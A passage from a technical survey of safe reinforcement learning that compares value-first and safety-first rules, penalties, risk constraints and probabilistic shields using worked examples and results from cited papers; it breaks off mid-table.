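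Tang and colleagues applied the method to hospital records of 20,940 patients, with 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor (a drug that raises blood pressure) doses. The reward was 100 for survival and −100 for death. At $\zeta=0.05$, half of the states had more than one acceptable treatment, with more choice in states where patients were healthier. Two statistical estimates put the value of the set-valued policy at 84.3 and 89.7, compared with 91.6 and 92.2 for the estimated optimal policy. These estimates come from past records, not from treating patients under either policy, and Tang and colleagues stress the limits of such estimates.

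In some states, very high doses of both drugs were nearly equivalent to no treatment. Tang and colleagues suggest that these patients may have been so ill that the choice made little difference to survival. A reward based only on survival doesn't account for how much more invasive the high doses are, so a second criterion could matter a great deal here.

A second opinion can even improve the first objective if the model is imperfect. Milani Fard and Pineau had people play a game in which they clicked through Wikipedia to find as many pages as possible containing a target word. Players who saw hints from a policy with $\varepsilon=0.1$ found the word "marriage" 2.63 times on average, compared with 1.94 for players without hints and 1.88 for the computer alone. The improvement was statistically significant for three of the four words with enough data. For the fourth, "animal", the computer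 did much worse than people, and its hints made no clear difference.

### Reducing side effects within a slack

In the medical examples, a person supplies the criterion that the reward leaves out. Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein (2020) instead have the agent learn it. They study negative side effects, which occur because the agent's model ignores some aspect of the world. Designers find these effects hard to foresee, so the agent learns a penalty for them from feedback it receives as it works. It then plans with its original task as the first priority and reducing the penalty as the second, giving up no more than a set amount of value, called the slack, on the task. Saisubramanian and colleagues tested several forms of feedback in three domains and report that the approach reduced side effects.

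Suppose the warehouse robot's shortest route crosses a puddle and splashes people at a workbench. Its model includes neither the puddle nor the people, so at first it takes that route. After some complaints, it learns a penalty for driving through the puddle. If a dry route is one step longer and the slack covers that step, the robot switches to it. If every dry route is longer than the slack allows, the robot keeps splashing people, however many complain, until the designer increases the slack or changes the order of the objectives.

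## Can a penalty or a constraint give the same policy?

A designer can subtract a penalty from the reward for each failure, or maximise reward under a limit on risk, instead of ranking value above risk. Either method can produce the value-first policy, but only with the right penalty or limit. Finding that number can take as much work as applying the value-first rule directly.

### How small a penalty puts value first

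Suppose the agent loses $\lambda$ points when it fails, on top of any loss that the reward already includes. It then maximises $V^\pi(s)-\lambda\rho^\pi(s)$. In the example with states $s_0$ and $s_1$, an agent that starts in $s_0$ has four deterministic options:

| Policy | Expected return | Failure probability | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ | 10 | 0.10 | $10-0.10\lambda$ |
| $b$, then $d$ | 10 | 0.30 | $10-0.30\lambda$ |
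| $c$ | 9.9 | 0 | 9.9 |
| $b$, then $e$ | 9.9 | 0 | 9.9 |

The agent selects $a$, the value-first choice, when $\lambda$ is between 0 and 1, and one of the two riskless policies when $\lambda$ is above 1. When $\lambda$ is exactly 1, it is indifferent between $a$ and the riskless policies.

Thresholds like these exist in every finite problem where rewards are undiscounted and every episode ends. The penalised problem is an ordinary MDP, so we only need to compare deterministic policies, and there are finitely many of them. As $\lambda$ grows, each policy's score falls along a straight line that starts at the policy's value and has the policy's risk as its slope. The value-first policy starts at the highest point and falls more slowly than any other policy that starts there. Another policy $\pi$ can overtake it only if $\pi$ has both a lower value and a lower risk, and the two lines then cross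 at

$$\lambda=\frac{V^*-V^\pi}{\rho^*-\rho^\pi}.$$

The smallest crossing point, $\lambda_0$, is positive because all the crossing points are. For every $\lambda$ between 0 and $\lambda_0$, the agent follows the value-first rule. When $\lambda$ is large enough, the lines with the lowest risk are above all the others, and the highest of these belongs to the safety-first policy.

The gap between the two regimes can be wide. In the warehouse with the crane, every penalty between about 2.6 and 200 points sends the robot through the forklift bay, a route that is optimal under neither order.

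The threshold also depends on where the agent starts. From $s_1$, the choice is between $d$ and $e$, and $\lambda_0$ is $0.1/0.30=1/3$. With $\lambda=0.5$, an agent that starts in $s_0$ chooses $a$, as the value-first rule requires, but an agent that starts in $s_1$ chooses $e$, although the rule requires $d$. To match the rule in both states, $\lambda$ has to be below $1/3$.

A designer can find a small enough penalty without comparing all the policies. Let $g_{\min}$ be the smallest positive loss of value from any single action. Suppose a policy takes an action that isn't value-optimal in a fraction $q$ of its runs. It then loses at least $q\,g_{\min}$ in value on average. It can't lower the failure probability by more than $q$, because it takes only value-optimal actions in its other runs. This reduces the expected penalty by at most $\lambda q$, so if $\lambda<g_{\min}$, no such policy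 does better than the value-first rule. In the example, $g_{\min}$ is 0.1, which is below the thresholds for both states.

But the designer needs $Q^*$ to compute $g_{\min}$, and a designer who has $Q^*$ can prune the actions directly. Guessing a penalty is unreliable because the threshold $\lambda_0$ can be arbitrarily close to 0. If $c$ were worth 9.9999 instead of 9.9, $\lambda_0$ would drop from 1 to 0.001. A penalty of 0.0005 would still work in theory, but it would separate $a$ from $b$ followed by $d$ by only 0.0001 points. An agent that estimates values from experience could easily miss a difference that small.

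No fixed penalty works if rewards are discounted, failures are not, and the agent can run indefinitely. At step $t$, all future rewards carry a factor of $\gamma^t$, but the penalty for a failure is still $\lambda$, so the agent acts as if the penalty were $\lambda/\gamma^t$. With $\gamma=0.9$ and $\lambda=0.01$, this reaches 1.9 at step 50, and an agent in $s_0$ at that step takes a riskless action instead of $a$. The agent therefore shifts from the value-first rule to the safety-first rule over time. Discounting the penalty as well would prevent this, but the agent would then minimise the discounted risk, which underweights late failures.

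### How large a penalty puts safety first

Designers more often want a penalty large enough to put safety first, and it may have to be very large. In Freire and Delgado's river problem, swimming from twenty places above the waterfall saves almost 10,000 metres of walking and carries a risk of about 1.6 in a trillion. The walker takes the bridge instead only if the penalty for drowning exceeds about 6 quadrillion metres of walking. Swimming from farther upstream is safer still, so the penalty needed to rule out swimming altogether is even higher.

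In *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods*, Paternain, Calvo-Fullana and colleagues (2019) study a related method that gives the agent a bonus for each step it spends in a safe state. They note that the size of the bonus has no straightforward relation to the probability of staying safe, and that a large bonus can produce an agent that is safe only because it never reaches its goal.

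Some researchers have derived penalties that are certain to be large enough. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (Thomas, Luo and Ma, 2022) assumes that actions have no random effects. Each action then either leaves the agent able to stay safe forever or makes a violation inevitable. For example, a car that is too close to a pedestrian to stop can no longer avoid a collision. The paper also assumes that an inevitable violation happens within $H$ steps, which for the car is the time it needs to brake to a standstill. After a violation, the agent is stuck and loses $L$ points at every step.

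Let rewards lie between $r_{\min}$ and $r_{\max}$. An unsafe action can earn at most $r_{\max}$ for $H$ steps before the losses begin, and a safe action allows the agent to earn at least $r_{\min}$ forever. The safe action is therefore always better if

$$\frac{r_{\max}(1-\gamma^{H})-L\gamma^{H}}{1-\gamma}<\frac{r_{\min}}{1-\gamma},\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad L>\frac{r_{\max}-r_{\min}}{\gamma^{H}}-r_{\max}.$$

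With rewards between 0 and 1 and $\gamma=0.99$, a loss of about 0.11 per step is enough for $H=10$. The required loss rises to 1.7 for $H=100$ and about 151 for $H=500$. The bound grows exponentially with $H$ because the losses come after the crash and are discounted more than the rewards the agent collects before it.

Thomas and colleagues built this bound into an algorithm that updates the penalty as it observes new rewards and uses a learned model to predict ten steps ahead. In simulations of walking and running robots, its returns were similar to those of several other safe-learning methods, with far fewer violations.

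When actions have random effects, a safer policy may reduce the failure probability only slightly, so the penalty has to be larger. *ROSARL* derives a bound for undiscounted problems in which each episode ends either in a goal state or in an unsafe one. The designer replaces the reward for entering an unsafe state with a number below the "Minmax penalty",

$$\bar R=\min\Big\{R_{\min},\;(R_{\min}-R_{\max})\frac{D}{C}\Big\},$$

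where $R_{\min}$ and $R_{\max}$ are the lowest and highest rewards. The diameter $D$ is the largest expected number of steps that any policy needs to end an episode, from the worst starting state. The controllability $C$ is the smallest difference that switching from one policy to another makes to the failure probability, measured in the state where it makes the most difference. The definition has to leave out pairs of equally safe policies. Otherwise $C$ would be 0 in many problems, including the one with $s_0$ and $s_1$, where $c$ and $b$ followed by $e$ both carry no risk.

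When $R_{\min}\le 0\le R_{\max}$, the bound works because a riskier policy can earn at most $(R_{\max}-R_{\min})D$ more than the safest one before the penalty, and in some state it is at least $C$ more likely to fail. A penalty larger than $(R_{\max}-R_{\min})D/C$ therefore makes the riskier policy worse in that state.

*ROSARL* illustrates the bound with the chain-walk problem. The agent starts in $s_0$ and should reach $s_3$ while avoiding the unsafe state $s_1$. Action $a_1$ leads to $s_2$ with probability $1-p$ and to $s_1$ with probability $p$. Action $a_2$ reverses these probabilities. From $s_2$, the agent reaches $s_3$ with probability $1-p$ at each step and otherwise stays in $s_2$. The agent loses one point at every step, so failing at once can give a higher return than a long wait in $s_2$.

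Comparing the expected returns of the two actions shows that the agent prefers the safer one exactly when entering $s_1$ costs more than $1+1/(1-p)$ points. The following table compares this threshold with the Minmax penalty and with versions that leave out one of its two factors:

| $p$ | Safer action | Penalty needed | $D/C$ | $D$ alone | $1/C$ alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $a_1$ | above 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
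| 0.4 | $a_1$ | above 2.7 | 10 | 2 | 5 |
| 0.9 | $a_2$ | above 11 | 12.5 | 10 | 1.25 |

A penalty slightly larger than $D/C$ is enough in all three cases. The diameter alone is too small for $p=0.4$ and $p=0.9$, and the controllability alone is enough only for $p=0.4$. This fits the experiments in *ROSARL*, where the diameter alone gave the worst results and the controllability alone worked when $p$ was close to 0.5.

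The paper's theorem also includes the claim that any penalty smaller than the bound leads to an unsafe policy. The middle row contradicts this, because the bound is 10 but a penalty of 3 is enough to make the policy safe. The Minmax penalty is therefore best understood as sufficient but often larger than necessary.

Computing $C$ and $D$ exactly would require the failure probability and expected duration of every policy. In *ROSARL*, the agent instead uses the difference between its highest and lowest value estimates as the penalty. This leaves out $C$, but the estimates fall each time the agent fails, so the penalty keeps growing. In a grid world with lava, large fixed penalties slowed learning and small ones left the agent unsafe, while the learned penalty balanced speed and safety well. The learned penalty also increased when the agent's moves became more random. In a harder simulated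 navigation task, the method failed far less often than three other algorithms, two of which used constraints, but it earned lower returns. *An Unreasonably Simple Approach to Safe RL* (Nangue Tasse, Nemecek and colleagues, 2026) presents the same learned penalty as a method that works with any reinforcement learning algorithm and adds no settings to tune.

The method applies only when entering an unsafe state ends the episode. It also treats all unsafe states as equally bad, so a household robot would try as hard to avoid breaking a vase as to avoid hitting a baby. The paper suggests smaller penalties for milder harms, but the method would then no longer guarantee the lowest failure probability.

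### Setting a limit on risk

In a constrained MDP, the designer doesn't have to price a failure. Szepesvári (2020), in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, describes it as an MDP with several reward functions, one of which sets the objective while the others restrict which policies the agent may follow. For value and risk, the problem is

$$\max_\pi\;V^\pi(s_0)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \rho^\pi(s_0)\le\theta.$$

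With a limit of $\theta=0.05$, an agent in $s_0$ can't always take $a$, because its risk is 0.10. The best deterministic policy within the limit returns 9.9. A coin toss between $a$ and $c$ does better, because it meets the limit exactly and returns 9.95. The best policy changes with the limit:

| Limit $\theta$ | Best policy | Return |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $c$, or $b$ then $e$ | 9.9 |
| 0.05 | $a$ half the time, otherwise a riskless policy | 9.95 |
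| 0.10 | $a$ | 10 |
| 0.20 | $a$, with $b$ then $d$ up to half the time | 10 |
| 0.30 or more | any mixture of $a$ with $b$ then $d$ | 10 |

The constraint forces the agent to take the value-first action only when the limit is exactly 0.10. If the limit is lower, the agent has to give up value. If it is higher, the agent may take on extra risk for no extra return, because nothing in the problem rewards it for staying below the limit. The right limit is $\rho^*(s_0)$, which the second stage of the value-first rule computes. A limit equal to the lowest achievable risk gives the safety-first policy instead, as Shakerinava and colleagues illustrate for a limit of zero. No policy satisfies a limit below the lowest achievable risk.

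A penalty can't reliably replace the limit. With $\theta=0.05$, any $\lambda$ below 1 gives a risk of 0.10, which is above the limit, and any $\lambda$ above 1 gives a risk of 0. At exactly 1, $a$, $c$ and every mixture of the two are optimal, so the penalty gives the agent no reason to choose the even coin toss, which just meets the limit. Paternain and colleagues show that, when policies are flexible enough, varying the penalty traces out the same set of best compromises between value and safety as varying the limit. But Chen, Subramanian and Paternain (2023), in *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, caution that no fixed $\lambda$ is generally guaranteed to give the same solution as the constraint. *Reward Is Enough for Convex MDPs* makes the broader claim that a reward that stays the same over time cannot express a family of problems that includes constrained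 MDPs.

The coin toss also shows that a constraint isn't a consistent preference over lotteries. Under the limit of 0.05, the designer prefers $c$ to $a$, because $a$ is too risky. Mixing each option with $c$ by a coin toss reverses this preference. The designer prefers the toss between $a$ and $c$, which returns 9.95 within the limit, to the toss between $c$ and $c$, which is just $c$ and returns 9.9. This reversal violates the independence axiom. Shakerinava and colleagues note that constrained MDPs violate both independence and continuity, whereas lexicographic orders violate only continuity. They trace the need for randomisation to this difference.

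### Why a limit leads to coin tosses

The value-first rule also constrains the agent by requiring it to achieve the highest possible value, but this requirement never forces it to randomise. The geometry of the set of policies explains the difference, at least for undiscounted problems in which every episode ends.

Let $x(s,a)$ be the expected number of times that the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$. These numbers can't be negative, and in each state they have to balance, because the agent leaves a state as often as it starts in it or enters it:

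$$\sum_a x(s,a)=\Pr(s_0=s)+\sum_{s',a'}P(s\mid s',a')\,x(s',a').$$

Both the value and the risk are weighted sums of the counts $x(s,a)$. The weights are the action's expected reward for the value and the chance of failing on that step for the risk. Choosing a policy therefore becomes choosing a point in a solid with flat sides and corners.

In the example, an agent that starts in $s_0$ has to satisfy $x_a+x_b+x_c=1$ and $x_d+x_e=x_b$. Therefore $x_a$, $x_c$, $x_d$ and $x_e$ add up to 1, and their possible values form a tetrahedron. Its four corners are the deterministic policies in the first table of this section, and every other point is a mixture of them.

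Corners are deterministic in general. If a policy visits $m$ states, its counts must satisfy $m$ balance equations, and a corner can have at most $m$ positive counts. Each visited state needs at least one positive count, so each has exactly one, and the agent takes a single action there.

Requiring the highest value keeps only the points where $V=V^*$. No policy has a value above $V^*$, so the plane $V=V^*$ touches the solid without cutting through it. The points it touches form a face of the solid, which can be a corner, an edge or a whole side. The corners of a face are also corners of the solid, so they are deterministic policies. In the example, the plane touches the edge between $a$ and "$b$ then $d$". Risk is also a weighted sum, so it reaches its minimum on this edge at one of the ends, here $a$.

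A limit such as $\rho\le 0.05$ usually cuts through the solid. It removes the corner at $a$ and creates new corners where it crosses the edges. One is halfway along the edge between $a$ and $c$, where the agent tosses the coin. Because the limit adds one equation, a new corner can have at most $m+1$ positive counts. The agent therefore never has to randomise in more than one state to satisfy a single limit.

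### Different answers from different starting states

The limit applies to the whole run, so danger in a state that the agent rarely reaches counts little toward it. Suppose the agent starts in a new state $t$ and goes to $s_1$ in 1 run out of 10. The other runs end safely. An agent that always takes $d$ in $s_1$ fails with probability $0.1\times 0.30=0.03$. This is within the limit of 0.05, so always taking $d$ is the best plan from $t$.

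An agent that starts in $s_1$ under the same limit can't always take $d$, because it would then fail with probability 0.30. It can take $d$ in only one run out of six and has to take $e$ in the others. The two plans therefore differ in $s_1$, and no single policy is best from both starting points. The value-first rule takes $d$ in $s_1$ wherever the agent started. Shakerinava and colleagues point out that lexicographic orders keep this kind of uniform optimality, which constrained MDPs can lose.

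This can also make a plan hard to follow. If the agent starts in $t$, reaches $s_1$ and then plans again with the same limit of 0.05, it will usually abandon $d$ for $e$. To carry out its original plan, it has to accept a 30% chance of failure in $s_1$ because only one run in ten reaches that state. That may be reasonable for the owner of a large fleet of robots, who cares about the overall accident rate, but it is less reasonable for somebody standing next to a robot that has just reached $s_1$. A designer can instead limit the risk separately in every state, but that can cause other problems, such as the endless switching that Lee and colleagues found.

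### Setting a limit on the loss of value

The designer can also reverse the roles of value and risk by minimising the failure probability subject to $V^\pi(s_0)\ge V^*(s_0)-\delta$, as Pineda, Wray and Zilberstein do with a total slack $\delta$. When $\delta=0$, the solutions are exactly the value-first policies from $s_0$. To reproduce the value-first rule this way, the designer therefore needs to know the optimal value, but not how much risk to allow.

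With a small positive $\delta$, the result stays close to the value-first rule. In the example, the agent can use the allowance by taking $c$ with probability $10\delta$ and $a$ otherwise. This lowers the risk to $0.10-\delta$ as long as $\delta$ is at most 0.1. In general, the threshold $\lambda_0$ determines how much safety the agent can buy. Any policy that reduces the risk below $\rho^*$ loses at least $\lambda_0$ points of value per unit of risk that it removes, so every policy within the allowance has

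$$\rho^\pi(s_0)\;\ge\;\rho^*(s_0)-\frac{\delta}{\lambda_0}.$$

As $\delta$ shrinks to 0, the lowest achievable risk therefore rises to $\rho^*(s_0)$. If $\lambda_0$ is tiny, though, even a very small allowance makes a large difference. When $c$ is worth 9.9999, an allowance of 0.0001 removes all the risk. A linear-programming solver's rounding tolerance also acts as an allowance, so the solver may return $c$ instead of the value-first policy even when the designer asked for an exact optimum. Many designers would be happy with that outcome.

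The constraint $V^\pi\ge V^*$ also prevents endless delay. It applies to the reward the agent actually collects, so it rules out a delivery robot that stays put forever, even when rewards are undiscounted.

### Why limiting the average cost doesn't limit the chance of failure

Many algorithms for constrained MDPs limit the expected total cost of a run instead of its failure probability. For example, Chemingui, Deshwal and colleagues (2025), in *Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, learn from a fixed dataset under a limit on cumulative cost. Chen and colleagues warn that such a limit can allow a violation in every run, as long as the violations are small enough on average.

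Suppose a robot runs for 100 steps at a time and must spend at least 95% of its time in safe states on average. It could cross a forbidden zone for five steps in every run, which gives a failure probability of 1. It could also stay out of the zone in 95 runs out of 100 and spend the other five entirely inside, which gives a failure probability of 0.05. Both policies meet the requirement, with an average of five steps per run in the zone.

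To guarantee a failure probability of at most $\delta$ over $T+1$ steps, Paternain and colleagues tighten the limit. They require the average share of time in safe states to be at least

$$1-\frac{\delta}{T+1}.$$

For 100 steps and $\delta=0.05$, this is 99.95%, which allows at most 0.05 unsafe steps per run on average. A failed run has at least one unsafe step, so at most 5% of runs can fail.

The tightened limit also excludes policies that the designer would accept. A robot that fails in 1 run out of 50 and then spends 20 steps in the forbidden zone has a failure probability of only 0.02. But it averages 0.4 unsafe steps per run, eight times the new limit. Chen and colleagues bound the return that the designer gives up in this way. If $\hat P$ is the best return under the tightened limit and $P^*$ is the best return under a direct limit on the probability, then

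$$\hat P\;\le\;P^*\;\le\;\hat P+\hat\lambda\,\delta\,\frac{T}{T+1}.$$

Here $\hat\lambda$ is the penalty weight that corresponds to the tightened limit. It measures how much return the agent could gain if the limit were slightly looser. The bound assumes that the agent can represent any policy. It is tight when safety is easy to achieve, because $\hat\lambda$ is then small, but it can be loose when safety requires giving up a lot of return.

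If costs are discounted, a limit on the average gives even weaker guarantees, because failures far in the future hardly count. Paternain and colleagues can then guarantee safety only up to a chosen time, and only if a much safer policy exists. With $\gamma=0.99$, their theorem guarantees a 95% chance of staying safe for 100 steps if some policy stays safe forever with probability at least 0.9998. For 500 steps, the required probability is about 0.999997.

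Cost and probability no longer differ if the designer uses Huh and Yang's flag to count only the first failure in each run, without discounting.

*Stochastic Shortest Path Problem with Failure Probability* (Otsubo, 2024) considers problems where an agent should reach a goal at the lowest cost, and limits the probability of failure directly. Failure means never reaching the goal, so an agent can't satisfy the limit by waiting forever. Earlier methods for these problems either assign a finite penalty to failure, which has no clear relation to the resulting failure probability, or consider only the policies with the lowest failure probability. Otsubo allows every policy whose failure probability from a given starting state is at most $\epsilon$. As in the example with $a$ and $c$, the best policy may have to choose at random between deterministic ones.

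Otsubo tested the method on a simulated robot that moves at constant speed past two obstacles and steers with random errors. A detour to the right of one obstacle is safer but longer than the route to its left. The policies with the lowest failure probability usually take the detour, while those with a limit of $\epsilon=0.05$ take the shorter route more often. Each approach has two versions. One minimises the average cost of successful runs, and the other also counts the cost of failed runs. They gave the following results over 100,000 simulated runs.

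| Policy | Cost of successful runs | Collisions with obstacles | Collisions with walls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest risk, successful runs only | 19.34 | 9 | 0 |
| Lowest risk, all runs | 19.32 | 12 | 0 |
| Limit of 0.05, successful runs only | 16.10 | 2,735 | 279 |
| Limit of 0.05, all runs | 16.11 | 2,764 | 250 |

The limit lowers the cost by about 17% and raises the collision rate from about 0.01% to 3%. Whether that is a good trade depends on what the robot might hit. The collision rate stays below the permitted 5% partly because Otsubo's method overestimates the failure probability. Its discount factor of 0.999 makes each step of a successful run count as a small fraction of a failure, which adds about 1.6 percentage points to the estimate for a 16-step trip.

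The limit counts all failures equally, so it gives the robot no reason to prefer a mild collision to a serious one. Otsubo repeated the test after raising the cost per step following a wall collision from 1 to 100. The version that counts the cost of failed runs then stopped hitting the walls.

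## How do shields choose, and what do they do when no action is safe enough?

A limit on risk applies to the policy the agent ends up with, and the agent may fail many times while learning it. A shield checks every action before the agent takes it, so it can limit the danger from the first episode onward. It needs a model of how the agent can fail, but it needs no information about the rewards.

### Filter by risk, then choose by value

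A basic shield works as follows:

1. For each state $s$, compute the lowest failure probability that the agent could achieve from there with any of its actions. Call it $\beta(s)$. It solves the risk equation with $A(s)$ in place of $A^*(s)$.
2. Give each action the risk $\beta(s,a)=\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,\beta(s')$, the chance of failure if the agent takes $a$ and then acts as safely as possible. Allow the action if $\beta(s,a)\le\theta$.
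3. Let the learner maximise reward using only the allowed actions.

A shield can give the learner the list of allowed actions in advance, or it can replace the learner's proposed action if that action isn't on the list. Heck and colleagues call these designs pre-shields and post-shields.

In the example with states $s_0$ and $s_1$, the threshold has the following effect:

| Threshold $\theta$ | Allowed in $s_0$ | Allowed in $s_1$ | Best plan | Return | Failure probability |
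|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | $b$, $c$ | $e$ | $c$, or $b$ then $e$ | 9.9 | 0 |
| 0.10 | $a$, $b$, $c$ | $e$ | $a$ | 10 | 0.10 |
| 0.30 | $a$, $b$, $c$ | $d$, $e$ | $a$, or $b$ then $d$ | 10 | 0.10 or 0.30 |

A shield removes actions that are too risky, and the agent then takes the highest-valued action that remains. The value-first rule instead picks the least risky of the value-optimal actions. The difference matters most when the highest-valued action is very dangerous. In the warehouse with the crane, a shield with a risk threshold of 0.05 removes the route that the value-first robot takes.

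However, the shield does not break ties in value between the actions it allows. The ledge and the forklift bay both pass a threshold of 0.05 and have the same value, so the learner may well choose the ledge, which is five times as risky. In the last row of the table, the learner may choose $b$ and then $d$, even though $a$ would earn just as much with a third of the risk.

A designer can fix this by applying the shield first, then choosing the least risky of the allowed actions that tie for the highest value. The shield's lists of allowed actions don't depend on the rewards or on what the agent learns, so they define an ordinary, smaller MDP. As long as every state keeps at least one action, the two-stage procedure for the value-first rule applies to this MDP unchanged. With discounted rewards, the resulting policy has the highest value of all policies that use only allowed actions, and the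 lowest failure probability of those with that value.

The order of the steps matters because pruning by value first would leave only the route under the crane, which the shield would then remove, leaving no route. The tie-break can't reuse $\beta$, because $\beta$ assumes that the agent continues safely, and an agent maximising value may not.

### Why a limit on each action doesn't limit the whole run

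$\beta(s,a)$ is the risk of taking action $a$ in state $s$ if the agent acts as safely as possible afterwards. The shield does not require the agent to do so, and if the agent keeps taking allowed risks, its total risk can far exceed the threshold.

Heck and colleagues give an example with three states in a row. In each of the first two, the agent can take a harmless action or one that fails with probability 0.1. In the third, every action fails with probability 0.1. Suppose the threshold is 0.2. The risky actions in the first and second states each have a risk of $0.1+0.9\times 0.1=0.19$, so the shield allows both. An agent that takes both fails with probability 0.271.

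The gap grows with the length of the run. If the agent can take an avoidable 1% risk of failure at each of 100 steps, a shield with a threshold of 0.02 allows every one. An agent that takes them all fails in about 63 runs out of 100.

A threshold of 0 avoids the problem. An action with no risk leads only to states from which the agent can stay safe for certain, so the agent always has another risk-free action. Shields originally took this form, which can be very restrictive. In a small slippery corridor that Heck and colleagues tested, such a shield allowed only 2% of the choices made by an agent that ignored safety.

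Many shields also look only a limited number of steps ahead, which hides risks that come later. Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, tested a shield that estimates the transition probabilities while the agent learns. It allows an action if the agent could then stay safe for the next $h$ steps with probability at least 0.95. In one test problem, the agent chooses between two roads, each 100 steps long, one of them safe and the other more rewarding but dangerous. In another, it visits checkpoints near a gravity well and can leave early. The final policies had these average results over 100 repetitions:

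| Steps ahead | Two roads: reward | Two roads: failures | Gravity well: reward | Gravity well: failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 9.57 | 40.1% | 24.61 | 47.1% |
| 50 | 9.57 | 40.1% | 19.36 | 13.2% |
| 75 | 9.57 | 40.1% | 13.55 | 6.9% |
| 100 | 5.12 | 0.0% | 8.27 | 4.0% |
| 200 | 5.12 | 0.0% | 1.24 | 1.5% |

In the two-roads example, the shield makes no difference until its lookahead reaches the end. In the gravity-well example, each extension makes the agent safer but reduces its reward.

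### Keeping an account of the risk

A shield that records how much risk the agent has already taken still can't determine the total risk. It observes only the path the agent follows, and the total also depends on what the agent would have done on other paths.

Heck and colleagues prove that this rules out a perfect shield. Suppose a robot enters the left or the right room with equal probability. Each room has a safe exit and a shortcut that is certain to destroy the robot, and the limit on the total risk is 0.5. A robot that takes the shortcut in only one of the rooms fails with probability 0.5, which is within the limit, but one that takes the shortcut in whichever room it enters always fails. When a robot in the left room tries to take the shortcut, the shield has no information about what the robot would have done in the right room. A shield that blocks either shortcut therefore interferes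 with a policy that meets the limit, and one that allows both lets through a policy that exceeds it. The theorem holds for every limit strictly between 0 and 1.

Heck and colleagues therefore consider shields that achieve only part of this ideal:

- An **optimistic shield** assumes that the agent acts as safely as possible on every path it didn't take. It adds up the extra risk of each choice, weighted by the probability of getting that far, and switches to the safest actions when the sum would exceed the limit minus $\beta(s_0)$. In the three-state example this margin is $0.2-0.1=0.1$. The first risky action uses up 0.09 and the second would need another 0.081, so the shield blocks it. In the example with two rooms, it allows both shortcuts.
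- A **pessimistic shield** assumes that the agent acts as dangerously as possible on the other paths. It allows a risk only after enough safe choices. In the three-state example, the agent can take the second risky action if it avoided the first. This shield guarantees the limit, but in the experiments it was overly conservative.
- A **saturated shield** also guarantees the limit, and it allows so much that allowing any further policy would break the guarantee. For the two rooms, it could allow the left shortcut and block the right one, or the reverse.

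To approximate a saturated shield, Heck and colleagues start with the safest actions and go through a record of choices the agent proposed. They add a choice only if the worst policy the shield would then allow still meets the limit. The result depends on the order of the record, because an early addition can use up the allowed risk and leave too little for a more useful one.

The method also works without an existing record, as long as the shield changes only between episodes. If the shield instead started each episode with both shortcuts blocked and allowed each one as soon as the robot chose it, the robot would take the shortcut in both rooms and always fail, even though allowing either shortcut alone meets the limit.

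The table shows the failure probabilities of agents that ignore safety, under a limit of 0.2. The numbers in brackets are the share of the agents' choices that each shield allowed. The fixed-increase shield has no memory and blocks any action that raises the lowest achievable risk by more than a set amount. The last column is for shields built from a record.

| Problem | No shield | No risk allowed | Fixed increase | Built from a record |
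|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slippery corridor | 0.125 | 0 (2%) | 0.125 (74%) | 0.125 (97%) |
| Battery management | 0.479 | 0 (77%) | 0.479 (100%) | 0.097 (91%) |
| Drone delivery, small map | 0.240 | 0 (21%) | 0.240 (100%) | 0.200 (66%) |
| Drone delivery, large map | 0.912 | 0 (16%) | 0.139 (92%) | 0.200 (74%) |

The fixed-increase shield exceeds the limit in two of the four problems, where it blocks nothing. On the large map it happens to stay within the limit and allows more than the shield with a guarantee. The better results often require memory. A version of the record-based shield that considers only the current state does well in battery management, but on the large map it is as restrictive as a shield that allows no risk.

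Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, avoid the impossibility result by having the agent commit in advance to where it will spend its risk. They add a number $q$ to the state, called the safety level, which caps the failure probability from that point on. It starts at the overall limit $p$. With each action $a$, the agent also chooses a level $q(s')$ for every state that might come next, subject to

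$$\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,q(s')\le q\qquad\text{and}\qquad q(s')\ge\beta(s').$$

The agent therefore can't pass on more risk on average than it has, and it can't commit to a level of safety it can't achieve. In the two-room example, the robot starts with a risk level of 0.5. It can assign 1 to the left room and 0 to the right, which allows only the left shortcut, or it can assign 0.5 to both and toss a coin in whichever room it enters.

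Every policy that follows these conditions meets the limit. In an unsafe state, $\beta$ is 1, so the level there must be 1, and no level is negative. If we stop each run at its first failure, the average level after $k$ steps is at least the probability of having failed by then. The first condition keeps this average at or below $p$.

The guarantee holds only if $\beta$ is not too low. Ordinary value iteration can underestimate the risk, so Hamel-De le Court and colleagues use algorithms that compute an upper bound. The agent always has an allowed action, because it can take the safest one and pass on the level $\beta(s')$ to each possible next state $s'$.

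*RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) uses a simpler budget. It divides the overall limit $\epsilon$ into per-step allowances $\epsilon_t$ that add up to at most $\epsilon$. The agent has one policy for its task and a backup policy trained only to avoid failure. At step $t$, the shield lets the task policy's action through if the risk of taking it and then following the backup policy is below $\epsilon_t$. Otherwise the backup policy chooses the action.

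Their theorem states that the total risk stays within $\epsilon$ if the backup policy's own risk at the start is below $\epsilon$. This condition is too weak. Suppose $\epsilon=0.05$ and a robot has a risk allowance of 0.025 for each of two steps. At the first step it has only one action, which fails with probability 0.045. At the second it can take a safe exit or a shortcut that fails with probability 0.024. The backup policy takes the safe exit, so its risk at the start is 0.045 and the condition holds. The shortcut is also within the step's allowance, but taking it raises the total risk to $0.045+0.955\times 0.024\approx 0.068$, which exceeds $\epsilon$.

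The allowances limit only the extra risk compared with always following the backup policy. The total risk is therefore at most $\epsilon$ plus the backup policy's risk at the start, so it stays within $\epsilon$ if the backup policy can avoid failure entirely.

Equal allowances are also very strict. With a limit of 0.05 and 100 steps, each allowance is only 0.0005. Goodall and Belardinelli suggest a running budget instead. After each step, the shield subtracts only that step's chance of failure, then adjusts the remaining budget for the fact that the agent survived.

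They compared their method with safety levels on four tasks, with the transition probabilities known to both:

| Task | Required probability of safety | Step allowances: return | Safety | Safety levels: return | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Media streaming | 0.96 | −21.4 | 0.951 | −26.0 | 0.990 |
| Bridge crossing | 0.95 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.933 | 0.978 |
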